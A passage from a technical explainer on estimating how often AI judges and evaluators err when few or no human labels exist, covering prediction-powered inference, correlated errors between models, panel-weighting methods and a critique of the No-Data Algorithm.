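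Prediction-powered inference is a popular alternative. It takes the evaluator's approval rate on all answers and subtracts the amount by which its approval rate on the labelled answers is too high. If the evaluator approves 38% of all answers, and its approval rate on the labelled ones is 2 percentage points too low, the estimate is 40%. A tuned version gives the evaluator's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has less sampling error than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

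Their formulas let us compare the methods on the evaluator from the worked example, which had a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and a base rate of 0.40. The table assumes 200 randomly chosen human labels and a practically unlimited number of unlabelled answers.

| Method | Standard error of the share of good answers (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.5 |
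| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 |
| Tuned version | 2.5 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is no better here than averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the evaluator. The tuned version is as precise as an average of about 400 human labels alone.

The Rogan–Gladen correction works even when the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad answers from the unlabelled set, as long as the evaluator's two error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues varied the share of good answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the unlabelled set. Their estimate stayed unbiased, while the estimate from prediction-powered inference became biased.

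They also found that human labels alone can work better than the correction. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using the same number of human labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. The corrected 95% intervals there contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

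*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much any such correction can reduce the need for human labels. If a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model it is grading is right, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels. In the paper's tests on two benchmarks, when judges gave yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When the judge Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain was also slightly more than twofold for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

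Dorner and colleagues also proved that a high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts will be correct 82% of the time and its average score will match the model's accuracy, even though the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

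*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* makes slightly better use of a small labelled set by keeping the judge's two error rates within ranges that the human labels support. Within those limits, it looks for the failure rate and error rates that together best explain all the data. This prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce. Its mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of competing methods, about the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Fitting separate error rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. If the limits are wrong, however, they can introduce a bias that more data won't remove.

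A labelled set can also measure the evaluator's error rate directly, with no discriminator and no assumption about shared errors. If the true rate is 15%, labelling 200 randomly chosen cases estimates it with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 10% to 20%, half as wide as the 12% to 32% that the disagreement bounds allowed.

The team can still get a more precise estimate from those labels by using the discriminator to choose which cases to label. In the example with 22% disagreement, the team could label 100 disagreements and 100 agreements instead of 200 random cases. The disagreements show how often the evaluator is wrong when the two differ, and the agreements give an estimate of *b*. If the errors are independent, weighting each group's result by its share of all cases reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about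 550 random labels. The estimate of *b* would be rough, since only about two of the 100 agreements would be shared errors, but without labels from that group the team could not estimate *b* at all.

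## Shared errors and unrepresentative hard cases

The estimate that the evaluator is wrong on 15% of last night's code was calculated from a disagreement rate of 22% and a discriminator error rate of 10%. It assumes that the evaluator and the discriminator make their mistakes independently, and that the discriminator is wrong as often on last night's code as on the labelled cases. If the two models share more errors than chance would produce, the evaluator is wrong more often than estimated. If the new code is harder for the discriminator than the labelled cases were, the evaluator may be wrong less often than estimated.

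### Why one model repeats its mistakes

In this example, the disagreement identity puts the evaluator's error rate at 0.12 + 2*b*, where *b* is the fraction of cases that both the evaluator and the discriminator get wrong. The evaluator is wrong on 22% of cases if it shares half of the discriminator's errors, and on 32% if it shares all of them. The independence formula gives 15% regardless of *b*.

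The discriminator and the evaluator are likely to share errors when a team builds the discriminator from the evaluator's own weights, because both models then have the same gaps in knowledge and the same misconceptions from their training text. A few hundred labelled cases can teach the discriminator where to set the boundary between good and bad answers, but they are unlikely to supply a fact that the network never learned. If a flaw leaves no trace in the evaluator's activations, neither a probe nor the evaluator's verdict will reflect it.

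A lenient evaluator also shares errors with other evaluators simply because it accepts so much. The small model answered YES to all 1,200 logical arguments, so it shared every error the probe made by accepting a false conclusion.

Even so, a model and a probe on its activations don't always fail on the same cases. In a synthetic task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that on 65% of wrong reasoning traces, a probe detected an error while the model stated high confidence. So the worst case of 32% is probably too pessimistic for many tasks, but these results don't show how close the true figure is to 15%.

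### Measured correlations

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into the overlap that chance would produce and the extra overlap due to correlation. In the notation used here,

b = e_J × e_D + ρ √(e_J(1 − e_J) × e_D(1 − e_D))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and its maximum depends on the two error rates. Combining this with the disagreement identity shows what each correlation would mean for the running example.

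| Correlation between errors | Share of the discriminator's errors that the evaluator also makes | Evaluator's true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 29% |
| 0.49 (the maximum here) | 100% | 32% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which sounds weak, raises the evaluator's error rate from 15% to 21%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language model judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority vote of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong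 9.1% of the time.

In the running example, a correlation of 0.39 would mean an evaluator error rate of about 28%. Kohli's items may overstate the problem, because a third of them came from the group on which people disagreed most, and several judges may reasonably reject the same debatable label. But the correlation was also high, at 0.44, on a test where the judges chose the better of two answers and the panel was right 92.7% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering the sentence questions raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Reasoning can make an evaluator more accurate, as earlier examples showed, but it doesn't necessarily make its errors more independent.

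Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true, and looked only at the false claims. Their results are relevant to the more careful method in the previous section, which treats good and bad answers separately but still assumes independence within each group. When the researchers adjusted the models' verdicts to accept claims as often as probes on the models' activations did, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer, and their errors were no less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models).

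A more accurate discriminator helps even if its errors are no more independent of the evaluator's, because the two cannot share more errors than the discriminator makes. Reducing the discriminator's error rate, e_D, from 10% to 2% guarantees that the evaluator's error rate is within 2 percentage points of the disagreement rate, rather than within 10.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These percentages show that models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, but they can't replace ρ in the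 formula because they leave out how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It measures similarity by comparing how often two models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. It compares each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so the trend isn't just due to companies reusing their own models. Replacing a discriminator with a stronger model may therefore reduce e_D while increasing the share of the discriminator's errors that the evaluator also makes.

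### Sharing errors with the model that wrote the answers

The evaluator can also share errors with the model it grades. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers by Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

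Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors inflate accuracy estimates by using one model, the judge, as the source of the answer key for the others. When the judge and another model chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture.

Shared errors are a particular problem for a discriminator trained on flaws that people or other models planted. If the code to be graded comes from a model like the evaluator, its natural bugs will tend to be ones that such models overlook. The discriminator may then miss more bugs than it did in testing, and the evaluator may miss the same ones.

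### Using a discriminator from another family

The evidence suggests that building the discriminator from a different family of models usually helps only a little or not at all.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation (simpler probes) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation (logistic probes) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
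| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accepted (simpler probes) | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accepted (logistic probes) | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a higher average error correlation between model families (0.60) than within them (0.48), but the difference was indistinguishable from zero after the study adjusted for the models' abilities and the subject.

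Tests of models that check other models' work have also been disappointing. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had an auditor check quotations that other models had offered as evidence about a claim. Switching to an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), two models each reviewed reasoning from their own family and from others. They caught a larger share of the faulty reasoning from their own family in two comparisons and a smaller share in the other two, with differences of 7 to 12 percentage points.

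These studies mostly compare different models from one family, such as a small and a large Llama. A trained discriminator is usually more similar to the evaluator than those models are to each other, because it starts from the evaluator's weights. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer to this case. Small models gave rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Using a different model could therefore help more than the table suggests, although two answers to the same prompt are probably more alike than a prompted verdict and a trained discriminator's verdict.

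The remaining correlation would still matter. In the running example, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the evaluator's implied error rate from 27% to 23%, still well above 15%. A team choosing between two discriminators should compare their accuracy and count the errors each shares with the evaluator. It should not assume that a different company's model will be more independent.

### When the unlabelled cases are easier or harder

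Suppose the discriminator is wrong on 20% of last night's code instead of 10%. The disagreement rate is still 22%, and if the errors are independent, the evaluator's true error rate is

(0.22 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 3%

The team's estimate of 15% is now far too high. If the discriminator is wrong on only 5% of the new code, the evaluator's error rate is 0.17 / 0.90 = 19%, so 15% is too low. This second situation may be common, because ordinary work is presumably easier than the test cases.

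Harder cases don't guarantee a pessimistic estimate, however, because the models may share more errors on them. If the discriminator is wrong on 20% of cases and the evaluator shares half of those errors, the evaluator is wrong on 22%.

Researchers have studied the change from easy to hard cases mainly by training models to answer questions, not to judge answers. In an early study, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, for example moving from high-school to college science. They measured

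share recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, including for linear probes. Hase and colleagues suggested that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. They also warned that performance might begin to decline when the difference in difficulty was large.

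A model trained on easy questions can recover most of the gain from training on hard ones and still have a much higher error rate on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose an untrained model scores 60% on hard questions, one trained on hard questions scores 70%, and one trained on easy questions scores 69%. The share recovered is 9 of 10 points, or 90%. But if the easy-trained model scores 90% on easy questions, its error rate rises from 10% on those to 31% on the hard ones. The accuracy estimate relies on the error rate being the same for both, and Hase and colleagues found that models did worse on harder questions by every measure of difficulty they tried.

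Later work is less encouraging, even about training. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to rank questions from six datasets by difficulty, and divided each dataset into ten levels. Models trained on a single level improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank with the distance between levels, and models sometimes did worse than they had without training.

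Discriminators may generalise to harder problems better than models that write answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained to write mathematical solutions transferred poorly between easy and hard problems in either direction. According to Kordi and colleagues, the same work found that reward models, which score answers, could generalise to harder problems. Results for models that write answers are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple planning problems improved results on complex ones with every method except ordinary fine-tuning, though accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

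A team may not know whether its new cases are harder for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, had little relation to difficulty for models. A programmer who considers last night's code routine therefore can't infer that the discriminator's error rate on it will be low.

The most direct evidence about discriminators comes from Yao and Koller, who trained theirs on news text and tested them on news and on the Brown corpus, which contains other kinds of writing. One discriminator, which checked part-of-speech labels, performed almost identically on both. Another, which checked sentence structure, recognised 45% of the correct outputs on news but only 34% on the Brown corpus, while the rate at which it recognised incorrect outputs hardly changed.

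Judges' error rates can also carry over well when the new feedback differs little from the labeled feedback. *Beyond Consensus* used human labels for some models' feedback on student programs to estimate judges' error rates, then applied those rates to another model's feedback. The resulting estimates of the share of valid feedback were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. But all the models commented on the same 366 programs, so this doesn't show that the rates would hold for different programs or for professional code.

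### How choosing hard cases distorts the results

Cases chosen because evaluators failed on them make evaluators look worse than they are in ordinary use. Suppose the evaluator is right on 62% of the hard cases and on 95% of everything else. If one in ten ordinary cases is hard, its overall accuracy is

0.10 × 0.62 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 92%

If three in ten cases are hard, the figure is 85%. A team can make this correction only if it knows how common hard cases are and has labels for some easier ones.

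Selection can also create a judgement gap where none exists. Suppose two judges, A and B, are each right on 90% of ordinary cases and make independent errors. If a researcher keeps only the cases that A got wrong, A will score 0% and B will score 90%, even though they are equally good. The effect is smaller if their errors are correlated, and it would be smaller still if a third model had chosen the cases. The same problem arises when a researcher selects cases that the evaluator got wrong, with the evaluator in A's position and the discriminator in B's.

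The same selection also distorts the rate of shared errors, which a team can otherwise measure directly on labelled cases. In the earlier example with 400 held-out cases, the discriminator made 88 errors and the evaluator 152. If the errors were independent, about 33 would be shared. If the team instead found 50, the evaluator would have shared 57% of the discriminator's errors on those cases, and the team could use this rate as a starting point for the unlabelled cases. But if the team had kept only cases that the evaluator got wrong, the rate would be 100% regardless of how often the two models normally err together.

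Labelled cases can also leave out the worst flaws, because every source of labels misses some kinds of error. In the running example with 1,000 unlabelled cases, suppose both models approve 50 answers with a flaw that nobody can yet detect. The team would count these approvals as correct. The evaluator's true error rate would be 20% instead of 15%, but neither the disagreement rate nor the discriminator's measured error rate would change. More labels from the same source would miss the same flaws.

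### Partial checks

A team can test both assumptions by planting flaws in its own code from last night. This keeps the programming language, style and length of the real work, though the models may still respond to traces of editing. Suppose the team plants 200 flaws, the discriminator misses 20 and the evaluator misses 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 4 of the same flaws. If both miss 12, the evaluator has missed 60% of the flaws that the discriminator missed. With only 20 discriminator misses, that figure has a standard error of about 11 points, but it still casts serious doubt on independence. The test does not measure how often the models wrongly reject good code, or how well they catch natural bugs unlike the planted ones.

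Checking a random sample by laborious or slow methods avoids that last limitation. For mathematics and some software, the team can try to prove formally that an answer is correct. For forecasts, experimental proposals or code already in use, it can wait for the outcome. It should draw the sample before it knows which cases will be easy to settle. Otherwise the sample will over-represent programs that are simple to prove correct and flaws that cause trouble quickly.

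A modest sample of agreements can rule out a high rate of shared errors. If the team checks 100 randomly chosen agreements and finds no shared errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate of shared errors among agreements is below 3%. Agreements make up 78% of all cases, so *b* is below about 2.3%. The evaluator's error rate is then at most about 17%, if the discriminator's is 10%. Before the check, it could have been as high as 32%.

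The team can look for further shared errors where they are most likely. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two probes had both accepted by how close the less confident probe was to its threshold. Among the 10% closest to the threshold, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A classifier trained to find shared errors had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar datasets for one kind of probe, but only 0.64 on unfamiliar ones. Cases found this way can show what sort of mistake the models share, but adding them to the random sample as though they were typical would overstate how common shared errors are.

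Finally, the team can report how its estimate changes with the assumptions. The table shows the evaluator's error rate for different discriminator error rates on the unlabelled work, with the disagreement rate fixed at 22%.

| Discriminator errors that the evaluator shares | e_D = 5% | e_D = 10% | e_D = 15% | e_D = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| As many as independence predicts | 18.9% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
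| Half | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Three-quarters | 24.5% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| All | 27.0% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 42.0% |

If the evaluator shares exactly half of the discriminator's errors, its error rate equals the disagreement rate, whatever the discriminator's error rate is. For a given disagreement rate, harder cases imply a better evaluator if it shares less than half of those errors and a worse one if it shares more than half.

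The checks can show which part of the table is plausible. Suppose the team finds that the evaluator shares between half and three-quarters of the discriminator's errors, and believes that the discriminator is wrong on 5% to 20% of the new code. The team should then report an evaluator error rate of 22% to 32%, before allowing for sampling error. The original estimate of 15% is well below that range.

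## Estimates that use no labelled cases

Unlike the trained discriminator, several methods use no labels and instead rely on assumptions about the errors judges make.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges grade the same unlabelled answers as good or bad. Judges that are usually right will usually agree with one another, so their agreement rates contain information about their accuracy. A simple calculation can estimate each judge's accuracy from these rates if the judges make their errors independently, each judge is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and each does better than chance.

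Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Write *u* for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. If the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then

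u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32, u₂u₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ = 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for the second judge and 0.7 for the third. The better-than-chance assumption is needed because judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same rates.

Even when every assumption holds, estimating accuracy from agreement takes more answers than estimating it from labels with the same precision. With 1,000 answers, the agreement-based estimate of the first judge's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Checking about 145 of that judge's verdicts by hand would give the same precision.

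Estimating three accuracies uses all three agreement rates, so none is left to test the assumptions. Suppose the second and third judges come from the same model family and agree on 72% of answers instead of 62%. If their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, their errors have a correlation of 0.27, which is below the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured. The calculation gives accuracies of 0.80, 0.91 and 0.77, so the first judge, which is actually the best, appears worse than the second. A fourth judge would add three agreement rates and only one unknown, which could expose an inconsistency like this.

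Agreement between judges measures how well they track whatever they have in common, which may or may not be the truth, so adding judges will not expose a bias they all have. Suppose the three judges respond to how polished an answer is, and polish matches correctness in only 80% of cases. Their verdicts match polish 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, so they agree with one another exactly as often as before. The calculation again gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the judges' true accuracies are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62.

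*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. It estimates each judge's error rates separately for each true answer, so judges don't have to be equally accurate on good and bad cases. The calculation starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates as if that guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to calculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

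Weighting votes by accuracy gives better judges more influence. Suppose half of all answers are good, a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 approves an answer, and two judges with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 reject it. The odds that the answer is good are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96 to 1. These odds are nearly even, but a majority vote would clearly reject the answer.

### Weighting the judges on a panel

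Recent versions adapt this idea to language models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of each model and the reliability of each judge from the judges' choices between pairs of answers:

P(judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j*) = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Here *s* is a model's quality, and γ measures how strongly a judge responds to differences in quality. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the ranking.

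When ten judges were weighted, their ranking of 20 models from Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when every judge counted equally. The weights moved GPT-4 from third to first, but its score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, and both models' 95% intervals were more than 0.4 wide.

Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned, not correctness. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge that shares this preference will have a high γ, and a judge that ignores length will look unreliable.

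Ranking models takes less information than measuring their accuracy. Suppose a judge approves 60% of one model's answers and 50% of another's. If the judge is perfect, those are the models' accuracies. If it approves 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the accuracies are 40% and 20%, but the first model is still better. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can be ranked from the judge's scores alone when the judge gives only two scores, makes errors at the same rates for every model, and approves good answers more often than bad ones. With three or more possible scores, the ranking is generally uncertain without further assumptions. Error rates can also easily differ between models. Fiedler's judge, for example, was far better at grading one model's biology answers than another's.

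Rating scales also increase the number of error rates to estimate. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene method needs 20 for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers. One describes how sharply a judge's ratings rise with quality, and the other four are the thresholds between neighbouring ratings. Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five judges and measured how well their combined scores correlated with human ratings.

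| Material and number of items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| News summaries, 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Chat responses, 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Chat responses, 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations, 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations, 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

AGORA did best in every row, but never beat the plain average by more than 0.03. With only 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the average on all three kinds of material. AGORA usually beat the average on panels that included two related models. The weights were therefore still useful, but this doesn't show that the estimated reliabilities were right. Ahn acknowledges that the combined scores inherit any bias that all the judges share.

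### Asking one judge many times

A team with only one judge might ask it for the same verdict several times and treat the replies as a panel. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models, which judged each case ten times under each of three prompts. If two verdicts on the same case have a correlation of ρ, then N verdicts contain as much information as

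N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, ten verdicts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of verdicts is worth more than 1.25. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

A simple version of the Dawid–Skene approach assumes that a judge's repeated verdicts are independent, so it wrongly treats consistency as accuracy. If a judge accepts the same wrong answer all ten times, the calculation counts this as strong evidence that the answer is right. For each judge, Zhang and Martinez added the share of bad answers accepted to the share of good answers rejected. The simple version underestimated this total in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, by a median of 31 percentage points.

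Zhang and Martinez's own version allows for the correlation. On the balanced benchmark, its 95% intervals for the share of bad answers accepted contained the true value in 90% of settings. But the intervals were 53 points wide on average, so many would be of little practical use. Even for the judges that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the estimated total error was off by 10 points on average, although the true total was below 20.

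The method also requires judges to accept good answers more often than bad ones. All seven judges failed to do this on a harder dataset when the prompt did not include the correct answer. That setting was the closest in the study to grading work that nobody has checked.

### Finding the doubtful verdicts

A panel may be reliable overall and still get particular cases wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, introduce a method called SCUR for finding the majority decisions most likely to be wrong. It looks for three warning signs:

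- The panel as a whole does not clearly favour either answer.
- A judge is uncertain, or its confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts predict.
- The verdicts are sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile *z* among other unlabelled cases, then combines them:

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃))

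A case at the 50th percentile on two signs and the 90th on the third has a risk score of 0.71.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, 23% of the panel's decisions were wrong, but only 6% were wrong in the half that SCUR rated safest. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 34% and 20%. SCUR was only slightly better than simpler measures of uncertainty at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Its AUC was 0.794 on MMLU and 0.696 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.787 and 0.674 for the best alternative.

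Ba and colleagues needed correct labels to calculate these error rates. SCUR only ranks the decisions, so a team without labels would know which half to trust more, but not whether 6% or 20% of that half was wrong. The first warning sign also misses errors that the whole panel makes confidently. The other two may catch some of these, for instance if the verdicts change when the answers are swapped.

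### The No-Data Algorithm

A team can challenge a single evaluator to support its verdicts instead of comparing several judges. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) presents the No-Data Algorithm for doing this. The algorithm is inspired by zero-knowledge proofs, in which someone shows that they know a secret without revealing it.

The algorithm assumes that the correct label follows from a rubric. The rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria, and a further rule, such as a majority vote, combines the results into a label. The evaluator and a verifier both know the criteria. The evaluator claims to know how to get from them to the right label, and the algorithm tests that claim on each case:

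1. The evaluator produces a new example similar to the original, along with a label that it claims is right for both. It cannot change either one during the round.
2. The verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One compares the parts of the two examples, after breaking any compound criterion into simpler ones, and checks that each part of the original has a counterpart with the same results. The other checks that the two complete examples get the same result on every criterion in the rubric.
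3. If the evaluator fails, the test of that case ends. If it passes, another round begins, up to a total of *r* rounds.
4. After a failure, the algorithm reverses the evaluator's label with a probability that the user chooses.

The evaluator's success rate is the share of cases on which it passes every round. De Wynter treats this rate as the main measure of trust.

De Wynter states that an evaluator making an unfounded claim will escape detection with probability (1/4)^r after r rounds, or 1.6% for the three rounds used in the experiments. The proof assumes that such an evaluator can prepare for only one of the two challenges. The verifier chooses each challenge half the time, so an evaluator prepared for one has at least a 1/2 chance of passing each round, and at least a (1/2)^3, or 12.5%, chance of passing all three. The proof includes another factor of 1/2 for each round without justifying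 it. Under the proof's assumption, reducing the risk to 1.6% would take at least six rounds.

### Passing with a near-copy

An evaluator may also be able to prepare for both challenges by making a near-copy of the original. De Wynter's definitions rule out an exact copy but not a slightly altered one.

One experiment used strings of zeros and ones. The correct label for a string is 1 if it meets at least two of three criteria: it has an even number of ones; it starts with zero or contains 10101, but not both; and it has more than five ones.

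The string 0110111011 has seven ones, so it fails the first criterion. It meets the other two, and its correct label is 1. Swapping the eighth and ninth digits gives 0110111101, which has the same result on every criterion and on each part of the compound one. An evaluator could wrongly label both strings 0 and still pass both challenges, because neither challenge checks the label. It can pass by identifying which changes leave the criteria unaffected, even if it lacks the ability it is supposed to have, which is combining the criteria into a correct label.

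The experiment with ordinary language produced near-copies by design, because the prompt required the model to paraphrase the original while preserving its label and the reasons for it. Passing the challenges therefore showed that the model could paraphrase consistently, which is easier than judging correctly.

### Passing the challenges and getting the label right

De Wynter's theorem about accuracy assumes that the evaluator makes an unfounded claim exactly when it gets the label wrong. If the challenges detected those claims reliably, the success rate would nearly equal the accuracy. The experiments included correct labels, so the two can be compared.

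| Evaluator and material | Evaluator's and verifier's rubrics | Correct labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, strings | Same | 62% | 100% |
| o3-mini, strings | Same | 99.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian answers | Same | 76% | 86–88% |
| Decision tree, strings | Different | 54% | 5% |
| o3-mini, strings | Different | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian answers | Different | 52% | About 1% |

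The decision tree, a simple classifier, mislabelled 38% of the strings and passed the challenges on all of them. o3-mini failed the challenges on almost a fifth of the strings even though it labelled nearly all of them correctly. GPT-4.1 mislabelled about 24% of the West Frisian answers but failed the challenges on only 12–14%, so it must have mislabelled about 10% of the answers and still passed the challenges on them.

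De Wynter says the theorem does not cover evaluators that guess the right label but fail the challenges, because a guess without an explanation is not a reason for trust. That is reasonable for o3-mini's failures, but the decision tree has the opposite problem. Its success rate was perfect, and a team with no labels could not discover that its accuracy was 62%.

The very low success rates in the bottom half of the table come from evaluators using the wrong rubric. For the West Frisian answers, for example, the evaluator's rubric required a response in Dutch while the verifier's required West Frisian. The algorithm can clearly detect this kind of mismatch. It can also detect some incompetence, since a small Qwen model with no known proficiency in West Frisian had a success rate of only about 35% even with the right rubric. A low success rate is therefore a useful warning, but a high one does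 not establish that the labels are correct.

Assuming that the label follows from the rubric can hide the hardest part of the problem. One of the West Frisian criteria was that the response "must be correct", but including that requirement doesn't help if nobody can tell whether a piece of research is correct. If the rubric lists only specific faults, the algorithm will miss any that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. De Wynter acknowledges that the results depend on the quality of the rubric and that, when users write their own, the guarantee applies to that rubric and not to the unknown truth.

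The West Frisian experiment also depended on some labels, because de Wynter chose GPT-4.1's prompts before the test using cases with known labels. GPT-4.1 was both evaluator and verifier, so it could misread a criterion the same way in both roles.

### Scoring reviews by the information they share

Some evaluators write reviews instead of choosing a label. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, score a review by how much it helps a language model predict another reviewer's comments on the same work. Their measure, GEM, averages this quantity over many pairs of reviews:

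log P(other review | this review) − log P(other review)

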